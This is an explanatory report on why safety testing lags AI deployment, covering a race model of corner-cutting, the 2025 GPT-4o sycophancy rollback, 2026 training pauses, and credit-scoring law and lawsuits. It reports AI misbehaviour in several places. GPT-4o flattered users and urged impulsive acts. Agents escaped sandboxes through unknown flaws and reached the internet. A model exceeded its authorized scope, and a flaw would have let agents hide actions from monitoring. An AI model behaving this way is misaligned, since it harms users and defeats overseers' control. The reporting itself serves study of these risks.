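Finding a remedy faster shortens the total lag substantially only if the search takes up a large share of it. Suppose a fault in a hospital tool takes 36 months to notice, 12 to reproduce, 6 to remedy, 24 to adopt the fix and 6 to check it, or seven years in all. If AI agents find the remedy in two days, the lag falls by about 7%. For a chat assistant, the same stages might take 4, 2, 8, 1 and 3 weeks, and finding the remedy in two days would cut the lag by more than 40%. Automated research should therefore help most with products that one company both develops and runs.

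Agents can look for a fix only if someone already knows how to measure the fault. After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for that behavior, which agents could now use to look for remedies.

Chen and colleagues worry that some faults will appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt at a fix would take much longer than 30 minutes. Safety could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

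AI can help find faults, as Anthropic's automated analysis of Claude conversations did, but only those with access to the conversations can use it this way. AI is less helpful for the final check on advice, because simulated patients in the medical-advice trial did not reliably predict what real patients did.

Adoption of a fix still depends on contracts and budgets. A developer can update its own chat assistant for every user at once, but not the copies of an open model that other companies have already downloaded. A better training method doesn't help patients whose hospital keeps its old algorithm.

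## How competition changes testing and release dates

Testing before release can stop a fault from reaching anyone, but a developer that tests for another month may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If every developer reasons this way, they may all test less than any of them would like.

### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) expressed this worry as a small mathematical model. It describes a race to build the first very powerful AI, but they think it also fits other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

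In the model, *n* teams compete. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so any increase in safety slows a team by the same amount. Only the winner's safety level then affects the outcome. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

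A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and all of them choose the same safety level. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

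*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more

If two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.8, each benefits from cutting safety by 0.01. The cut adds 0.008 to a team's expected payoff by improving its chance of winning, and subtracts 0.005 by making disaster more likely if it wins. Both teams keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and loss from another cut are equal. Each team still has an even chance of winning, as it would if both were completely safe, but half of all races end in disaster, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

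Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
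| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Risk falls when competing teams care less about losing, and when winning depends more on capability than on cutting corners. Surprisingly, risk is lowest when no team knows who is ahead. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

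The effect of extra competitors depends on what the teams know. When each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is 10, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

These percentages aren't estimates for real companies, and two of the model's assumptions fit everyday products badly. The model has a single winner, but several chat assistants share the market, and a company that releases a month late loses only some sales. That should weaken the pressure to skimp on safety. But the model also assumes that a team suffers fully from any disaster it causes. When an assistant gives bad advice, the user bears most of the loss, so the developer has less to lose by skimping. Which of these differences matters more probably varies from one fault to another.

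### When customers reward safety, and when they don't

Armstrong and colleagues leave customers out, but it is easy to add them. Suppose each unit of safety still costs a team one unit of speed, but wins back *k* units because some customers prefer the safer product. A cut of *ε* then raises the team's chance of winning by only (1 − *k*)*ε*/*μ*. If nobody knows any team's capability, the teams settle at

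*s* = *μ*/((1 − *k*)*en*)

In the two-team case, the risk falls from 50% to 33% if customers care a quarter as much about safety as about speed (*k* = 0.25), and to zero if they care half as much (*k* = 0.5).

But customers can reward only the safety they can see. They may even prefer the less safe product, as they did with flattering advice. In that case, *k* is negative. With *k* = −0.5, the risk in the two-team case rises to 67%, higher than if customers ignored safety.

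Recruits can reward safety too. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says many people join the company because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell this to the employers they turned down. He says those employers then almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is an employer's account of its own appeal, and thezvi points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to cite such practices. Amodei doesn't claim that the effect is always strong enough, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives".

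### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. It is a good case for studying how a developer weighs safety against users' approval, because the company published two accounts of what went wrong. The longer one is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in ChatGPT in May 2024. Each combined many small changes to training that staff had first tested separately. OpenAI trains the model with several reward signals, which score its answers, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

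Adding a useful signal can end up rewarding flattery even if nobody decided to reward it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. The honest answer wins on the main signal alone, but if the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.65 to 0.60.

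The new version then went through OpenAI's usual checks. It generally scored well on standard test questions. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style.

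Although a few people were uneasy about the update, OpenAI launched it because users in the trial had responded well. It later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. The model's replies praised people too readily, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model gets with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

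The GPT‑4o episode lasted about five days, a much shorter lag than with the hospital algorithm. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Restoring the old model did not help anyone who had already quit a job or sent an angry message on the withdrawn model's advice.

Researchers already knew how to look for this fault. Ren and colleagues had compared sycophancy across models in 2024, and Strauss and colleagues' collection, which ends in March 2025, contains about 22 papers on sycophancy and other effects on behavior. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. But like the hospitals, OpenAI was slow to adopt existing research, including its own, and had not made it part of the launch process.

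Within days of the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block launches over behavioral problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a version before release. These were promises, so they don't show what the company later did.

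OpenAI also said it had relied too much on users' short-term reactions and would give heavy weight to their long-term satisfaction when training on their feedback. This should help with flattery that users tire of after a week. It may do little when an assistant encourages a bad investment and the user remains pleased with the advice until they lose the money.

Neither account mentions rivals, so the case is weak evidence that competition shortened the tests. It is better evidence that *k* can be negative, because users preferred the worse version and the company's usual measure of their preferences favored releasing it. OpenAI also acknowledged that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this use hadn't been a main focus of its safety work.

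### How long companies test

Two weeks before the update, on 11 April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report cited eight people familiar with the matter. Testers had six months for GPT-4 and days for o3, a new model. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester called the change "reckless", as City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports.

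OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation may let a shorter test cover as many questions as a longer one did. Ten people who each check 20 answers a day need 50 days to check 10,000, while a program can check them overnight.

Automation can't speed up trials with real users, though, and testers need time to think of questions nobody has asked before. The sources complained of too few resources as well as too little time.

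Outside testers can have even less to work with. A week before GPT-4.5's release in February 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, received an earlier checkpoint, a version saved partway through development. A former OpenAI employee told the *Financial Times* that testing checkpoints instead of the finished model is bad practice. OpenAI maintained that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. That may usually be true, but the GPT-4o update is a reason for caution, because changes that had each looked harmless caused problems in combination.

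Companies have a clear reason to want shorter tests. The leading model on Epoch AI's capability index typically stays on top for about seven weeks, so a six-month test would last longer than three such leads combined. Still, the evidence that competition caused the cut comes from unnamed people, and OpenAI's explanation could also be partly right.

Published safety reports could help outsiders judge a company's testing, but they leave gaps. OpenAI had committed to tests in which experts give a model extra training to find out how much it could help someone build, for example, a biological weapon. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Smaller changes may get no report at all, since OpenAI described its safety testing publicly only for big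 launches. It didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance, and it admitted that its release notes gave too little detail about the changes.

Most of this dispute concerned weapons and cyberattacks. Six more months of the same tests might have revealed a lot about the danger of misuse but nothing about the quality of pension advice. For everyday decisions, a company's choice of what to test for probably matters more than the length of testing.

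### Promises that depend on rivals

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply if a model has them. A framework could hold a company to its plans when a rival is about to overtake it, but some frameworks make an exception for that situation.

The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in that revision.

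The race model gives some support to this kind of exception. Suppose one of two teams keeps its safety level at 0.2 whatever the other does. If the other team stays at 1, it wins only 2% of races, and 78% of races end in disaster. If it drops to 0.5, it wins about 25% of races and the risk of disaster falls to 73%, because a moderately careful team now sometimes beats a reckless one. But if it drops to 0.1, below its rival, the risk rises to 86%. So the exception can reduce the danger a little if the company stays more careful than its rival, but the company itself judges whether it does.

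The argument doesn't apply well to everyday advice, because both companies' assistants are in use at the same time. If the careful company relaxes its standards, its customers get worse advice while the rival's customers get the same advice as before. Relaxing them would help only if it attracted many people away from the rival's worse assistant.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, a stronger commitment than most developers had made. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

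A leading team behaves similarly in the race model when everyone knows who is ahead. Its safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, so with *e* = 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3. The reasoning is understandable, since a company that stops while others continue may only hand the lead to someone less careful. But companies in a close race seldom have a significant lead, so a promise with this condition will rarely apply when the pressure to compromise on safety is greatest.

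### The pauses of 2026

Several companies nevertheless slowed down later in the year. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Like the race model, the letter describes each company and country as being under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, in case the world needs them, but didn't ask anyone to stop.

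OpenAI and Anthropic then delayed some of their work on their own.

| When | Company | What it held back | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Part of its training of frontier models | An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox | Two weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope | Shelved |
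| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | To improve security and alignment | At least six weeks |

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work during the August pause. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September.

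The September pause led OpenAI to fix the security flaws it had found before it resumed training on 1 October. The company had set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet.

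Outside checks took longer. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, published a review of OpenAI's internal systems three weeks after training resumed. Earlier in the year, they had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

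Anthropic's delay is the only one in the table that didn't follow a failure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had moved pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that dozens of technical staff had moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others would follow.

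If a company can give up six weeks of a lead of a few months, competition still leaves it some freedom to be careful. But outsiders have little way to check what Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. The post accepts that some delay happened, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk.

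The delay also covered only part of the company's work. Smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had released new models in September and on 9 November. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but had released a successor, Astra 6.2, by Thanksgiving, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

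### Slowing down together

A company that slows down alone takes a risk that it could avoid if its rivals slowed down too. In the two-team example, an agreement to stay completely safe would double each team's expected payoff, from 0.25 to 0.5, so selfish teams would want one. But each team would also want to break it, because a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 while the other stays at 1 gains 0.01 and loses only 0.005. The companies therefore need someone to enforce the agreement.

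The companies' recent statements fit this pattern. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest AI developers, after years of disagreeing on almost everything, endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. They signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month. On 30 November, Amodei called for binding rules, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to build the next one. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reported that no new laws had passed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

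Companies may have other reasons to want a slower race. The Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, cites a journalist's argument that each new model costs far more than the last, so investors can more easily see a path to profit if spending slows. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the November announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors approve of caution, because the company was joining a major stock index the same day, which obliges some funds to buy its shares. The article also warns that an agreement between competitors to slow down might count as illegal collusion, and says that OpenAI has asked lawmakers about this.

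David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford and their smaller rivals can't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives push companies toward bad outcomes, but argues that this is a reason not to let a leading company decide how fast the race should go. These objections are about who sets the pace, so they don't refute the claim that companies would be more careful if they could rely on their rivals to be careful too.

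Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary, and cited Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns. The other pauses in 2026 partly support him, since they also happened without a binding agreement. But most lasted days or weeks and followed incidents that were hard to ignore. They don't show that a company would hold back a popular product because of a fault its customers hadn't noticed.

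Others think all of this is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk from AI systems smarter than people very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. But a lender could test its credit model properly in much less time, without any international agreement.

### Whether the pauses helped with everyday decisions

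The companies behind the four delays in the table were worried that models would escape their controls, attack other computers or be stolen. None of the delays was a response to bad financial advice, biased lending or harmful recommendations. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to an everyday concern, because an agent that exceeds its authority is dangerous when it has access to someone's bank account. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, which came after release, is still the only clear case of a developer withdrawing a product because of the advice it gave.

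Some of the work done during the pauses could still help ordinary users. Better monitoring might catch an agent that makes payments its user didn't approve. Better alignment could also reduce sycophancy, depending on what Anthropic's staff choose to work on. But delaying the training of a language model doesn't help research on why reliable borrowers are refused loans.

The pauses were also short compared with the time research on people takes. Six weeks is about a tenth of the time the medical-advice trial took just to go from data collection to publication. A team that began a similar trial on the day Anthropic announced its delay would probably still be recruiting participants when training started.

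A company that pauses training can still put its existing models to new uses, and researchers have to keep up with those uses. For example, OpenAI introduced its dots agents in September, the same month it stopped training its most capable models.

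## How laws, lawsuits and risk controls slow deployment

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause in 2026 and when to resume. People outside a company can also slow deployment, or make the company pay for safety work it would otherwise skip. Legislators can require checks before a system goes into use, and courts can make a company pay for harm afterward. Supervisors, such as central banks, can inspect the controls a firm applies to its own systems.

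### When every system needs a test

Suppose a bank's business teams propose 50 new AI systems a year and its validators can test 40. If testing is optional, the bank deploys all 50, and ten go untested. If every system must be tested before it goes live, the bank deploys 40 and the other ten wait. Testing then keeps pace almost by definition, because the bank can't deploy systems faster than it tests them.

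The queue also gives the bank a reason to pay for more testing. If each of the ten waiting systems would save the bank £100,000 a year, delaying them all by a year costs it £1 million. Two more validators, who each earn £120,000 and test five systems a year, would clear the queue for £240,000. But the bank could also clear it at no extra cost by telling its existing validators to spend 20% less time on each system. Both options would comply with a law that requires only that someone test every system.

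### The EU's rules on credit scoring

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats a system as high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. The company that develops it must manage the system's risks throughout its life, check the training data for bias, and keep technical documents and automatic logs. The company must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it suitably accurate and secure.

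A lender that uses the system has its own duties. Before first use, it must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. It must then assign competent staff to oversee the system, and it must monitor how the system works and explain the system's role to any refused applicant who asks. A bank that builds its own model has both sets of duties. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

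The Act also lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions if they need it to detect and correct bias. This gives them a clearer legal basis for the kind of testing that many US lenders' lawyers discourage.

The developer of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance and can release the system without outside approval. Regulators can ask for the compliance documents later. The quality of the assessment will depend heavily on the developer's staff and on how often regulators check.

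The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect just six days earlier postponed them.

| Start date | Rules |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on some uses, such as manipulation that causes significant harm |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | High-risk duties for credit scoring, hiring and similar uses |
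| 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | High-risk duties for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys |

The law was delayed partly because European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. In this case, slow safety work held up the law while deployment continued.

The extra 16 months could lead to better tests, but they also give lenders time to deploy systems that the duties may never cover. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that deploys a credit model in November 2027 and then leaves its design unchanged could avoid most of the duties for as long as it keeps the model, which would give it a reason to put off improvements.

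The high-risk list includes hiring tools and the pricing of life and health insurance, but pension questions from users aren't enough to put a chat assistant on it. Social media feeds come mainly under the Digital Services Act.

### Lending rules in the US

The US banned discrimination in lending in 1974, and regulators long interpreted the ban as covering disparate impact. An executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to stop prioritizing such cases, and the consumer finance regulator has since removed disparate impact from its main credit regulation. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of their race or sex.

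Mortgages and rented housing are different because the Fair Housing Act covers them. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people can sue over disparate impact under that law, and an agency can't reverse the ruling. But lenders now face much less federal pressure to look for less discriminatory alternatives to their credit card models. Careful lenders may keep looking anyway, since a later government could restore the rule while the same model is still in use.

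Some states still enforce their own rules. The attorney general of Massachusetts alleged that Earnest, a student lender, used a model that took into account the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The state said this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants and that the company hadn't tested for such effects. In July 2025, Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to improve how it oversees its models.

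California has adopted rules on automated decisions about lending, housing, jobs and health care. From January 2027, a business that uses automated technology for such a decision must tell people beforehand, explain the decision if they ask and, in many cases, let them opt out. The rules apply only if the technology fully or largely replaces human judgment. A company can't avoid them by having someone approve everything at a glance, because the reviewer must understand the output and have the authority to overrule it. But California's privacy law exempts much of the personal data that banks hold under federal privacy rules, so many loan decisions may fall outside the rules.

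Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems in important decisions. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026. A federal executive order of December 2025 also required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A company that expects a rule to be postponed or struck down has less reason to prepare for it.

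A separate group of laws, including Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53, applies to frontier developers. SB 53 requires these companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents. It mainly covers catastrophic risks, which it defines partly as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A credit model that wrongly rejects 100,000 applicants one at a time would not meet that definition.

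The White House accord of September 2026 also concerns the largest AI companies. Six of them agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Neither the accord nor the frontier laws would require anyone to test a lender's credit model.

### Three lawsuits over automated decisions

How much a company spends on testing probably depends partly on what it expects to lose in court. Suppose a fault in a screening tool would cost renters $20 million, and a $3 million test would find it. If renters recover 10% of their losses, the company expects to pay $2 million, so it saves $1 million by skipping the test. Testing saves the company money only if renters recover more than 15%, but it is worth the price to society in either case.

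Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through hiring software made by Workday, and every employer rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability. A federal judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination in 2024 but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue. She accepted that a software company could be liable as an employer's agent if the employer had delegated screening to it. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. She did not decide in these rulings whether the software discriminates, and the case appears to be unresolved.

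In *Mobley v. Workday*, Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. That figure includes rejections by human managers, so it doesn't measure how many the AI features caused. The judge later ordered Workday to identify customers that had switched on certain AI features. Records from those customers could show whether many employers reject the same people, but courts often keep such records confidential.

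The SafeRent case began with Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts who applied for an apartment in 2021. She had a housing voucher, a public benefit that would have covered much of her rent, and a reference from a landlord who confirmed that she paid on time. SafeRent's software scored her 324, too low for the building, and the managers turned her down. The software's 11-page report didn't show how it had calculated the score.

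She and another renter sued in 2022. They argued that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic voucher holders because it counted debts unrelated to rent and ignored the voucher. SafeRent settled without admitting fault. In November 2024, a court approved a payment of about $2.3 million, and SafeRent agreed not to provide scores for voucher holders for five years unless an outside organization validates them.

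The fault alleged in the SafeRent case would have been hard to find with the data researchers normally use, since credit reports don't record housing vouchers. The settlement changed SafeRent's product for voucher holders across the country, but it came about three and a half years after the company's software scored Louis. Because there was no trial, the public never learned how the model weighed its inputs or how many reliable tenants it had given low scores.

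In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the hospital algorithm described earlier. They claimed that UnitedHealth had used a tool called nH Predict to override doctors and stop paying for care too early. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, a judge dismissed five of the seven claims but let two proceed based on the insurance contract, which said that clinical staff or doctors would make those decisions.

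The families say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal these refusals, and that more than 90% of the appeals succeed. For every 100,000 refusals, that would mean about 200 appeals, at least 180 of them successful. If only the patients who won their appeals were wrongly refused, the error rate would be about 0.2%. If nearly everyone who didn't appeal was also wrongly refused, it would be close to 100%. The 90% success rate on appeal is therefore very weak evidence of the overall error rate.

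The medical news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted, and the families relied on this reporting in their lawsuit. If the reporting is correct, a tool that the company described as decision support was close to making automated decisions. A researcher with only the model and its predictions could not have discovered the managers' instruction. The lawsuit can reveal more than the journalists did, because the court can order the company to produce internal documents.

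None of the three cases seems to have produced a public test of the model itself. They have revealed more about how companies use their systems, which researchers find particularly hard to study from outside.

### Cautious risk staff and hasty deployments

In late 2025, the Bank of England held three roundtables on AI with UK banks, global banks and insurers. According to its February 2026 summary, banks' risk staff, whose job is to challenge business teams' plans, remain cautious about AI, and their caution may delay its deployment. Participants disagreed about whether this caution was excessive.

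The summary suggests that the caution may arise because too few people understand the technology and because risk staff want to be able to show supervisors full proof of compliance. Hiring and training could shorten delays caused by the lack of expertise without weakening the checks. The time spent proving compliance may involve useful testing, but it may also go to writing down what everyone already knows.

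Firms also lost time to data protection assessments, different rules in different countries, and contract talks with AI vendors that didn't know what regulated firms need. Some of that time probably protects customers, since a bank may negotiate the right to audit a vendor's model. But a firm that spends two months redoing one country's paperwork for another doesn't find any faults in the model by doing so.

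The roundtables may overstate the harm from delay, since the participants' firms want to adopt AI. Even so, participants supported the existing rules, and several praised the Bank's standards for model risk management. But several doubted that banks could validate generative AI and agents by their usual method. If they are right, banks that keep using it will either build up a long queue of untested systems or approve systems that their validators don't understand.

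On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in firms' use of AI, with 20 short case studies according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The National Law Review reports that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to report a problem or challenge a decision, and adding these arrangements afterward left gaps in accountability. Some firms also had no formal process for testing and approving new uses.

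Both accounts can be true. The roundtables were for banks and insurers, which have large risk departments and long experience of supervision, but the FCA also regulates thousands of smaller firms. A single bank could fit both descriptions if it reviewed its credit models for months but quickly approved a customer chatbot because nobody thought of it as a risk model. The FCA's examples don't show how common each problem is, although The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA thinks many firms still invest too little in governance.

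Some firms hadn't planned what to do if they lost access to a model. According to the National Law Review, one had built its product around a single model and had to redesign the product when that model was retired. In the survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, many firms called their cloud providers both critical and hard to replace, but Lewis Silkin reports that only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them. This also matters for safety because a firm that can't manage without a model may keep using it after finding a serious fault.

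### The dispute over "wait and see"

In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the authorities of being too passive, describing their approach as "wait and see" in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). Berchem's *Hot off the press* reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said she wasn't confident that the financial system was prepared. The committee wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run stress tests specifically for AI. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, which would bring them under the financial regulators' oversight.

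The Bank of England rejected the description in April. It said its 2023 standards for managing model risk were designed to cover factors relevant to AI, and AI was one of its supervisory priorities for 2026. It was also studying whether AI agents that trade in financial markets might all react to a shock in the same way. The Bank agreed that stress tests could be valuable and said it was adding AI scenarios to its existing exercises. It said firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole financial system, but the risk could grow quickly.

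The Bank is right that it hasn't been idle. Its 2023 standards affect what banks do before they deploy a model, and the roundtables suggest that risk staff take the standards seriously. But many of the other actions it lists are surveys, discussions and research. The Bank also said it would act "when justified", so in a sense it is still waiting, though it is watching closely.

Part of the disagreement is about which harms matter. The Bank is mainly responsible for keeping banks and the financial system stable. A credit model could treat thousands of people unfairly without endangering any bank, so the lack of a threat to the system is little evidence that customers are treated fairly. Designating a cloud provider as critical wouldn't help those customers much, since the oversight is meant to prevent failures and disruption, not bad advice.

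The committee's pressure had some effect. In March the FCA responded to one of the committee's recommendations by promising to publish its practice examples, and it published them nine months after the committee's report. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the Treasury said it expected to make its first decisions on critical providers in 2026. LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns* reports that by the end of September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was saying that progress in testing and understanding AI "must accelerate". His view is fairly close to the committee's, although he was speaking about the most advanced models.

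The regulators still aren't asking for new AI laws. The FCA's examples create no new requirements, and its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the committee in October that his priority was to use its existing powers fully. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* finds that firms strongly prefer this approach to special rules for AI. The firms' support is good evidence that the existing rules are workable, but much weaker evidence that they protect customers.

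General rules are useful when technology changes quickly because regulators don't have to write a new one for each system. A firm is responsible for how it treats customers whether it uses a decision tree or an agent. Legal 500 reports that the FCA also plans to extend its incident reporting to significant AI failures and near-misses. Firms would then have to report faults they might otherwise fix quietly, which could help researchers if the FCA shares what it learns.

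But general rules help only where a regulated firm is involved, and general-purpose chat assistants are outside the FCA's remit. Rathi said the boundary might eventually have to move, but that this was for Parliament and society to decide. For now, the FCA's rules require a bank to test its pension chatbot for good results, but not the developer of a general-purpose assistant to do the same.

### The cost of delay, and checks that don't improve safety

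If FinRegLab's simulations are right, a year's delay in adopting better credit models could mean up to two million fewer card accounts in the US. The harm from a delay also depends on how long the product stays in use. Three months of validation is only 5% of the life of a credit model that a bank keeps for five years, but if a chat assistant changes every six weeks, the version being checked would be replaced before the check finished. Required tests before release therefore suit credit models well, while products that change quickly need shorter tests and much more monitoring.

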